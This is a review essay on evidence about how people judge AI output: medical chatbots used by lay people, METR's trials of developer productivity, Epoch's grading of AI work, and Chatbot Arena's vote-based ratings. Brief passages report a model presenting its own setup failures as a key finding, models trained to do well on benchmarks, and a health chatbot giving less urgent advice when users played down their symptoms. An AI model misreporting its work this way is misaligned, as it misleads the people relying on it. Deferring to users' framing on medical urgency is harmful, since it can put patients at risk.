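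*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot for health information at least once a month. It also cites a 2023 news story about a child whose chronic pain ChatGPT explained after 17 doctors had failed to. Such a story can show that a chatbot is able to explain a patient's symptoms, but not that it does so reliably. Bean and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, ran a randomised experiment to find out how ordinary users fare with chatbots.

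### The Oxford experiment

Three doctors wrote ten short cases, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each case until they all agreed on which of five levels of care was right: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors then read the cases without seeing the intended answers and listed the conditions each patient might have. Their combined lists became the answer key.

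Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK worked through one or two cases each, imagining that they had the symptoms themselves at home. For each case, they had to choose a level of care and name all the conditions they considered relevant to that choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before answering) or to a control group that could use any method they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

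The researchers also gave the full text of each case directly to the models, with the same two questions, 60 times per model. The table shows how the models did alone and how often they mentioned a relevant condition when participants used them.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
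| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in no more than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in no more than 44.2%.

VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, quoting the study, reports that the control group named a relevant condition in 47.0% of cases, so people did significantly worse at this with a chatbot than with their usual methods. VentureBeat puts the control group's advantage at 76%, but that figure compares odds, and the control group actually succeeded about 1.4 times as often. The chatbot users and the control group did about equally well at choosing care, which matters more to a patient than naming the condition. Both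 groups did better than the 20% expected from guessing, and both tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

### What the user left out and what the model suggested

One participant received the case of a patient with gallstones. In the message reproduced by VentureBeat, the participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting up to an hour, vomiting, and a connection with takeaway meals. They didn't say where in the abdomen the pain was or how often it came, although the case included both details. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as their answer.

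Nothing in the exchange would have alerted the participant to the mistake, because the reply fit the message. Indigestion is a reasonable guess about someone who feels sick after a takeaway. In real life, the pain would have gone within the hour, as it does with indigestion, and the patient might have thought the chatbot was right.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the information needed, and in just seven of those did the participant mention further symptoms later. This helps to explain why the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, when they had managed 95% alone. (The wording may explain some of the difference too, because the researchers asked the models outright for every relevant condition, whereas participants asked whatever they liked.)

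Information was also lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of final answers included one. The models typically suggested slightly more than two possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants wrote down, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

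The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model advised a participant in the UK to call part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency line. In the most serious example, two participants described the brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Either reply would have looked sensible to someone who saw only that one. But some participants noticed when a model had gone wrong and steered the conversation back.

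### Exam scores and simulated patients

Developers often cite medical exams as evidence that a chatbot is ready for patients. Bean and colleagues therefore tested the same models on 236 exam-style questions about the conditions in their ten cases. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but these scores had almost no relationship to how well participants did with the models' help. For several cases, a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

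A developer might test a chatbot with a second AI system playing the patient instead of a person, as Bean and colleagues did with GPT-4o. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they did badly on different cases. Their choices of care were also much more uniform than people's. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, the choices were either all right or all wrong across ten attempts.

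A model's score when tested alone therefore doesn't predict what a user will get from it. The exam and the full case description contain the relevant facts, already selected by someone who knows which facts are relevant. An ordinary user has to select those facts and then choose among the replies. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, concludes in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that developers should test these systems on real users, much as drug companies test medicines.

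The same statement quotes Rebecca Payne, a general practitioner and co-author, as saying that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous. The haemorrhage example supports her, but the experiment as a whole gives weaker support, since chatbot users chose the right care about as often as people who used a search engine. That isn't a high standard, though. In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) had 5,000 American adults judge written cases before and after an internet search. The search made them slightly better at diagnosis but no better at choosing care.

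Nobody in the Oxford experiment was actually ill. Participants were paid £2.25 and worked from a page of text. A person in pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to describe it well. A patient could also press on her stomach to find out where it hurts, which the participants could not. Most of the cases were common conditions, and the results might differ for rare ones.

### Answers that read well

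The Oxford participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones, a difficulty that an earlier study had examined directly. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". They found 56% of the answers highly accurate. The other 44%, for which most verdicts were "maybe" or "no", counted as low accuracy.

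Lay readers then saw a mixture of doctors' answers and AI answers of both kinds. In the first experiment, they guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each one and were right about half the time, as expected by chance. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In the second experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing where the answers came from. They used a scale from 1 to 5 for every question except whether the answer was valid.

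| Readers' judgement | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| I understand the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| It is trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| It is complete and satisfying | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| I would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers trusted the high-accuracy AI answers significantly more than the doctors' answers. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about the same as the doctors' on validity, trust and completeness, with no statistically significant differences. They were also inclined to follow the low-accuracy advice, about as much as the doctors' advice. However, they said they would probably look for more information too (3.88 out of 5), which might have kept some of them from acting on a mistake.

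A poor answer can sound responsible. In one exchange, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to, which a reader who knows nothing about lungs could easily mistake for caution.

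The doctors' answers were often harder to follow. One, about taping an athlete's fingers, is full of typing errors, and another begins by repeating the patient's question back to her. A readability formula found no significant difference between the three kinds of answer, but such formulas are based on syllable counts and sentence lengths, so they would not detect rambling. Readers found the AI answers easier to understand whether or not they were accurate. The most likely explanation for the ratings is that clear writing raises trust in right and wrong advice alike, although Shekar and colleagues didn't test this by varying only the clarity.

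The study's title slightly overstates its results. Many of the answers labelled "low accuracy" were mostly rated "maybe", so the label doesn't mean they were harmful. The physicians who sorted the answers also knew that an AI system had written them, which may have made their ratings harsher. When six other physicians judged answers from AI and from doctors without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. When physicians knew the source, they marked the AI answers down heavily. Some of the answers labelled "low accuracy" may therefore have been no worse than what the doctors wrote.

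Saying that one would follow advice is also different from following it. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, finds that studies of whether people follow chatbots' medical advice rely largely on what people say they would do. In some of those studies, unlike in Shekar's, people said they would follow a chatbot's advice less readily than a physician's.

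### How often advice changes people's minds

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, a randomised trial published in 2025, participants decided what level of care a case needed, consulted either ChatGPT or Ada, and then decided again. Ada is a symptom-checking app that asks users a series of questions. Participants' accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada and went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT.

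This is some of the best evidence that an automated adviser can help ordinary users. Most of the gain came from mild cases that people could treat at home. Participants recognised 13.1% of these before using Ada and 36.9% afterwards. With ChatGPT, the figure fell from 16.3% to 8.1%, so more people would have gone to a doctor needlessly. Both tools seemed to help people recognise emergencies, but the trial included too few to be sure.

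The trial also recorded what happened when Ada disagreed with participants. Of the 170 times that a participant was wrong and Ada gave correct advice, the participant switched to the right answer 63 times (37%). Of the 29 times that a participant was right and Ada gave wrong advice, the participant gave up the right answer eight times (28%). Wrong advice changed participants' minds at a slightly lower rate than correct advice did, and with so few cases the difference may be chance. Warning people to be more sceptical would therefore lead them to reject some good advice as well as some bad advice.

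### Tests of newer models

Developers have since replaced GPT-3 and all three chatbots in the Oxford experiment. Better models could help with the choice of care, which the old ones got right only 56.3% of the time even when given the full case description. They have much less room to improve at naming the condition, which the old models did correctly 94.9% of the time from the same description. A perfect model would have added five points, whereas accuracy fell by about 60 points when users consulted the chatbots themselves.

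Up to early 2026, chatbots had improved more slowly than one might expect at advising people what care to seek. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, giving each model every case ten times. The best, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. Some models that reason at length before answering had improved at recognising cases suited to self-care.

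In January 2026, researchers tested ChatGPT Health, the part of OpenAI's ChatGPT for health questions. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* reports that ChatGPT Health chose the right level of care for 93% of routine cases and 76.9% of urgent ones, but only 35.2% of non-urgent ones. In 51.6% of emergencies, it recommended slower care than the patient needed.

That last figure may partly reflect how the researchers asked the questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure (2026)* argues that the format of a test affects how many such failures it finds. For example, a test that makes a chatbot choose one answer from a list may misrepresent how it would answer a worried person in its own words.

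Other results of the test are harder to dismiss because they concern things that real users do. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that the product tended to advise less urgent care when users played down their symptoms or mentioned a friend or relative who did. A man with chest pain may be advised to seek less urgent care if he adds that his wife thinks it's nothing. The product was also less likely to show a suicide crisis line's number to users who described a specific plan to harm themselves than to users who gave no details. Somebody who tried the safeguard with a vague message would have seen it work and could reasonably have concluded that it was reliable. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* includes the complaint that there is no basis for predicting when the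 safeguard will appear.

These tests used written prompts and no members of the public, so they can't show whether newer models have narrowed the gap Bean and colleagues found. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Oxford experiment with the models people use at the end of 2026. Veeva's listing, *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, describes a similar Chinese trial that compared people using the chatbot DeepSeek with people using a search engine. The trial had 6,360 participants and finished in July 2025, according to AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

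### Chatbots that ask the questions

The most promising response to the Oxford findings is to have chatbots ask questions, as doctors do, instead of relying on patients to know what matters. Doctors ask where the pain is, when it started and what makes it worse, and often learn most of what they need this way. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late (2026)* cites a 1975 study in which doctors diagnosed 80 new outpatients after reading the referral letter and taking a history. In 66 cases, that diagnosis matched the one finally accepted. The paper uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first says and the information a model needs, and proposes testing whether chatbots ask the key questions before they give advice.

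*SymptomAI (2026)* provides experimental evidence that chatbots assess symptoms more accurately when they ask users for more information. It randomly assigned participants to five versions of a chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation. Two worked from the standard questions of a medical history, either asking all of them or skipping those that didn't apply. The other two chose their own follow-up questions, and were about as accurate as the two with the standard list. As a group, the four versions that drew out more information were more accurate than the user-led one, and the difference was far too large to be chance. The study shows that better questions improve the chatbot's assessment, but it doesn't show that users then made better decisions, the stage where the Oxford participants lost even more accuracy.

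Google has tested a medical chatbot called AMIE on real patients. It took their medical histories before appointments at a primary care clinic, while physicians watched every conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. By the Rule of Three, with no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Google's parent company paid for the study, which had no control group. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that patients were also highly satisfied. Satisfaction affects whether people will use such a service, but Shekar's readers were fairly satisfied with inaccurate answers too.

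More evidence may come soon. Google's *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports interviews with 33 people about a chatbot that asks for context, though a study that small can mainly show what users like. In November, Apple launched a health chatbot as part of a research study, according to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026). The most direct test is a trial listed in Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*. The Lahore University of Management Sciences is recruiting lay people and will randomly assign them to a standard chatbot or a structured one designed to fix the two Oxford problems, incomplete descriptions of symptoms and misread advice.

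Users can ask an ordinary chatbot to question them before it suggests anything, and then answer fully. This approach is untested, but it is a sensible guess because a plain list of questions succeeded in *SymptomAI*. The participant with the gallstones case would at least have had to say where it hurt. Users still have to decide what to do with the reply, and it helps to know before reading it which symptoms are emergencies. A sudden, extremely severe headache, for example, is a reason to get emergency help even if the chatbot recommends resting in a dark room.

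## Professionals judging AI in their own work

People who ask a chatbot about a headache cannot tell good advice from bad, partly because they lack a doctor's training. Professionals are trained in their own work. A programmer, for example, can read and run code from an AI system and point out what is wrong with it. People who have done the same work for years without AI should therefore be best placed to judge it by its results.

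### A trial with 16 programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to). The projects had 1.1 million lines of code on average, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years.

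Each developer listed tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each one would take with AI and without it. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, which took an average of two hours each.

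Defining the tasks before the coin toss made the comparison fairer. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or finished changes, and AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, for example by making the code longer.

The developers wrote down how long they spent on each task, including any changes colleagues requested in review, and usually recorded their screens. The main result therefore depends on the developers' own timekeeping, which was imperfect. Of the 128 recordings that the researchers labelled in detail, they set aside 54 because a developer had broken the rules, the recording had failed for more than a tenth of the time, or the reported time was more than 20% off. But the researchers got similar results with other measures of the outcome.

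| Who estimated | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecasting | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts, forecasting | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The 19% figure adjusts for the AI tasks, which happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. Without that adjustment, the figure is 34%. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* gives a confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time, so the true slowdown may have been small, but even the low end of the interval is far from a 20% saving.

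The slowdown result is dated, since it concerns tools that are well over a year old. Becker and colleagues also warned at the time that AI might speed up programmers on smaller or less familiar projects. The study is still interesting because experts used a tool for weeks on work they knew extremely well and were wrong about whether it had saved them time.

### Why the work felt faster

The developers were wrong about the difference AI made, but they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

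To estimate that difference, a developer needs to know how long the same task would have taken without AI. Suppose a task takes her 119 minutes with AI. If she thinks AI saved her 20%, she must believe the task would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes. Based on the trial's average, it would have taken 100. She can time the task with AI, but she has to imagine how long it would have taken without it, because if she repeated the task, she would already know how to do it.

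She could compare her AI tasks with her other tasks, but she would need a lot of them. Suppose her tasks take two hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, and AI really saves a fifth of the time, or 0.4 hours. With the same standards as for the herbal tea, the number of tasks she needs of each kind is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 1² / 0.4² = 98

That makes nearly 200 tasks, or about ten weeks of full-time work, and she would have to flip a coin to decide which ones to do with AI. The developers in the trial did about 15 tasks each, 246 in total, which was enough because the researchers pooled everyone's results and used the forecasts to adjust for differences in difficulty.

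Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, and several may also explain why the developers didn't notice it. Working with AI may be easier without being faster. When the developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible on screen. One said it "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. They may have liked it because it made the work less tiring, and mistaken that benefit for speed.

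The developers also spent time in small amounts that are easy to forget. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and all of them said they had to modify the code it wrote. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he gave up and did it himself. But a developer using an unfamiliar tool thought AI had saved him three hours. Saving that much time at once is probably more memorable than reading and rejecting a dozen suggestions that each took two minutes.

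The mistaken belief probably made the slowdown worse. Developers didn't have to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed, so any who realised it was slowing them down could have stopped using it.

Perhaps the developers got more done in the extra time. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, though this difference could be due to chance and longer code isn't necessarily better. But if this explained the slowdown, the developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks should have been slowed down more than the others, and they were slowed down less. Sixteen developers are too few to determine how much each factor contributed.

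### METR's follow-up

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. According to *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, it covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have saved no time in either group.

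METR considers these figures unreliable because a growing number of developers refused to take part. They didn't want to work without AI, even on some of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and that AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save her two hours out of ten, or 20%. If she leaves three of those four out of the experiment, she would measure a saving of only half an hour out of seven, or about 7%.

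Work done with AI had also become harder to time. A developer might start three AI agents on three tasks, answer some emails and come back an hour later to check the results. It isn't obvious how many minutes to count towards each task.

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

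METR also thinks that the missing tasks made its estimate too low. That is true if developers held back the tasks on which AI helps most, but the first trial gives some reason to doubt developers' judgement of which tasks those are. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the new data to check something similar. AI saved about 6% of the time across all tasks, but about 12% on those where developers had forecast a large saving. This suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much. However, the data are noisy, and the difference may be due to chance.

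The returning developers' 18% is close to the 20% that the first trial's developers wrongly believed they had saved. If those developers still believed at the end of 2025 that AI saved them 20%, they may have been about right. But that would be because the tools had improved, and the developers would be no better at noticing the next change.

### Self-estimates since the tools improved

*Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, from VibecodedThis, reproduces a METR chart from early 2026 in which technical workers estimate that AI makes their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. This can't be compared directly with time saved, since someone might use AI to take on more valuable tasks instead of doing the old ones faster. It is also the sort of estimate that was wrong in 2025, because it requires workers to imagine doing their jobs without AI.

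The best test of whether such estimates have become more accurate would be to repeat the first trial with current tools and ask the developers afterwards how much time they thought they had saved, but nobody seems to have published such a trial. The nearest substitutes compare what people say with what their employers' software records.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, compares developers' impressions of AI with records of their work. In a 2025 survey by DORA, a research programme on how software teams work, most respondents felt that AI had made them more productive. Records from the analytics company Faros AI showed that developers' changes were taking much longer to review. By May 2026, Faros had data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still producing more, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times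 faster than output.

These records suggest that a developer can be right that she finishes her own part sooner and still be wrong about whether her team does. She sees the code appear, but her colleagues have to review it and later fix the faults it causes. However, the records don't come from an experiment. Teams may have taken on harder projects as they adopted AI, and writing more software would normally produce more bugs.

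People can also deliberately raise output counts. VibecodedThis mentions that Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of employees' AI use after some employees gamed it.

*Vibe Coding* reports that Anthropic's staff estimated a large gain in their own productivity, and that each engineer was completing more changes per day. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, says internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

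Both could be accurate. If writing code takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it three times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.5 times as fast. An engineer who spends her day writing code could easily overestimate how much AI has sped up the whole project.

### Epoch AI grades models on its own work

In 2026, staff at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether AI could do their jobs. In an earlier, smaller test, described in *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his regular tasks, and the agents failed all of them.

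Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the larger test, which Epoch published in October. It had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Six models each got about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Staff then graded the results against a rubric listing what they would expect from a colleague's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of these requirements on average. They still count this as failure because they would have rejected or sent back every result if a person had submitted it.

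Some of the faults would have been hard for an outsider to spot. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Epoch's staff recognised this as a mistake in the setup, but a reader who had never run such an experiment might have found it interesting. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style.

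The second round, in November, included newer models. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch's staff gave Fable 5.2 about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra only 65%. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

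People who knew the work saw a 17-point difference between two models that the index rates as about equal. Hong and colleagues suggest this can happen because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models to do well on the benchmarks. Epoch's tasks also require judgement, such as deciding which of ten findings matters, and the models did worst at this.

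The test has only 11 tasks, so failing one completely lowers a model's score by nine points, and bad luck on two could account for a gap of 17. The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends on which tasks are in the test. Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

AI did much better when judged by a lower standard. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) describes a study that scored AI's work from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that it was useful without editing. By late 2025, AI scored at least 7 on roughly 65% of tasks, but its chance of a 9 never exceeded 50%. Epoch's 65% measures something different, the share of requirements that an average piece of work met, and none of that work was good enough.

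### Grading work and estimating savings

Epoch's graders seem to have judged AI well and METR's developers badly, but the two groups were answering different questions. The graders could see the finished work and knew what good work of that kind looks like. METR's developers were also strict about finished work. They rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions, and three quarters of them read every line of code it wrote. They went wrong when they had to estimate how much longer or shorter the work would have taken without AI, which they never saw.

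It is also easier to show that METR's developers were wrong than that Epoch's graders were right. Becker and colleagues could check the developers' beliefs against measured times. Nobody has a similar measurement of how good a research report is, so the 17-point gap rests on the graders' opinion. The graders were also judging candidates for their own jobs, which might have made them a little strict. In the study of medical answers by Shekar and colleagues, physicians marked AI answers down heavily when they knew that AI had written them.

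Comparing the verdicts of experts who grade separately is a partial check on their judgment. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had three experts independently assess social science research that AI had produced from four large datasets. The experts used a rubric, written in advance, that covered whether the data could answer the question, whether the method could support a causal claim, and whether the text matched the results. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each expert passed half of the papers, any two would agree on average on about five papers out of six.

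That is good evidence that the experts were responding to something in the work and not just to their own tastes, though all three could still have missed the same fault.

The same study shows that expert judgement can help before the work is finished. When AI handled the whole process, 72% of 100 runs had at least one critical failure. In another 100 runs, people had to approve the research question, the method and the decision to publish, and fixed computer code handled the data and the statistics. Only 16% of those failed. A smaller test suggested that the human approvals and the fixed code each contributed. Even with both, the method was too weak to support the causal claim in 35% of runs, so this remained the hardest problem to fix.

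A professional still can't tell from a grade whether using AI is worth her time. Suppose a report takes an Epoch researcher eight hours to write, and an AI system produces a draft that meets 82% of the requirements. If she can find and fix the remaining faults in two hours, she saves six. But if one fault is an experiment run with the wrong output limit, she may need a day to notice that the main finding is false and rerun the experiment. The draft gets the same grade in both cases, so she would have to time her work to learn which is more common.

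## Ranking chatbots by users' votes

Few people have the time or training to grade chatbots as Epoch's staff did. Many look up a public ranking instead, and the best-known one is based on votes by ordinary users. Researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena and is now run by a company called Arena, which reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

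*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how someone votes. A visitor types any question. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". She can continue the conversation until she is ready to vote. Then she picks the answer she prefers, calls it a tie, or rejects both answers as bad. The site tells her which models they were only after she votes.

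### From votes to a rating

Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead gives each model a rating, *R*, and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

If A is rated 100 points above B, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, A should win 1/1.56 of the votes, or 64%, and B the other 36%. A should win 91% of the votes with a 400-point lead, but only 51.4% with a 10-point lead.

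A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, so two models can be compared even if no user has voted between them. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time.

The ratings contain some chance error. When two evenly matched models have been compared 1,000 times, each model's share of the votes is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, equivalent to about 22 rating points.

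The ratings also only show how models compare with each other. If every model started making more mistakes to the same extent, the ratings could stay the same.

### Why votes are useful evidence

Arena avoids several problems that affect other ways of judging chatbots. Users write new questions, so developers can't train a model on them in advance, as they can with the questions in a published exam. Voters don't know which company's model wrote each answer, so a company's reputation can't sway them. The ranking also combines far more cases than any one user could see.

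Users also ask varied questions. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) sorted early questions into 600 topics, from poetry to medical queries, and the largest topic made up only 1% of the questions.

The researchers also tested whether voters agreed with experts. They asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge the answers from 160 past battles for each of two pairs of models. The students didn't know which model wrote each answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

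| Models compared | Voters agreed with each expert | Experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. Where voters agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other, the researchers attributed the gap mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

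These figures are less impressive than they look because GPT-4-Turbo was much better than the other two models. The experts preferred it in 83% to 89% of battles. Ignoring ties, a voter who knew which answers were GPT-4-Turbo's and always chose them without reading anything would have agreed with the experts more often than the real voters did. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether voters can distinguish two models of similar quality. The experts also had more time and a search engine, but they didn't necessarily have specialist knowledge of the questions.

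The same data contain better evidence for the ranking as a whole. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81.2% of battles, and the two experts preferred it in 89.4% and 86.9%. By the rating formula, the votes imply a lead of about 250 points and the experts' judgements a lead of 330 to 370. The voters picked the right winner but underestimated its lead. One would expect this if many of their mistakes were random, because random mistakes pull the result towards 50–50 without reversing it.

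More votes can't correct a mistake that most voters share. If people consistently prefer longer answers, for example, a million votes will measure that preference precisely but won't remove its effect on the ranking.

### The effect of length and formatting

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people compare answers with deliberate flaws. The raters judged answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Voters can see at once that an answer is short, but to notice a wrong date they have to know the right one or look it up.

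In August 2024 the site's operators tried to measure how much such things affected the ranking. The method they describe in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), called *style control*, adds terms for style to the rating formula. In simplified form:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + *g* × (difference in style)

The computer estimates *g* from all the battles at once. If the longer answer tends to win whichever models are being compared, *g* is positive, and a model that always writes long answers gets less credit for its wins. The operators measured the difference in length as a proportion of the two answers' combined length, so an answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts as barely longer than one of 500, but an answer of 40 tokens counts as much longer than one of 20. They measured differences in the number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text in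 the same way.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. In an otherwise even contest, an advantage of one unit on the length scale (presumably one standard deviation) would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 56%.

| Model | Original rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
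| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Three models that had tied for sixth place ended up 14 places apart. Someone who chose Grok-2-mini over Claude 3 Opus because it ranked higher may have been choosing longer answers.

But the corrected ranking may still be wrong. A longer answer is sometimes better, for instance when it shows the steps of a calculation. Style control can't separate votes for length from votes for the useful content that came with it, so it may rank a model lower than it deserves. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and positive or negative tone.

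Users' votes also reflect models' intelligence, not just their style. Using the site's data, the economist Caoui estimates that improvements in intelligence account for 61% of the average user's gain from better models, and 71% in coding.

### Checking the facts in the answers

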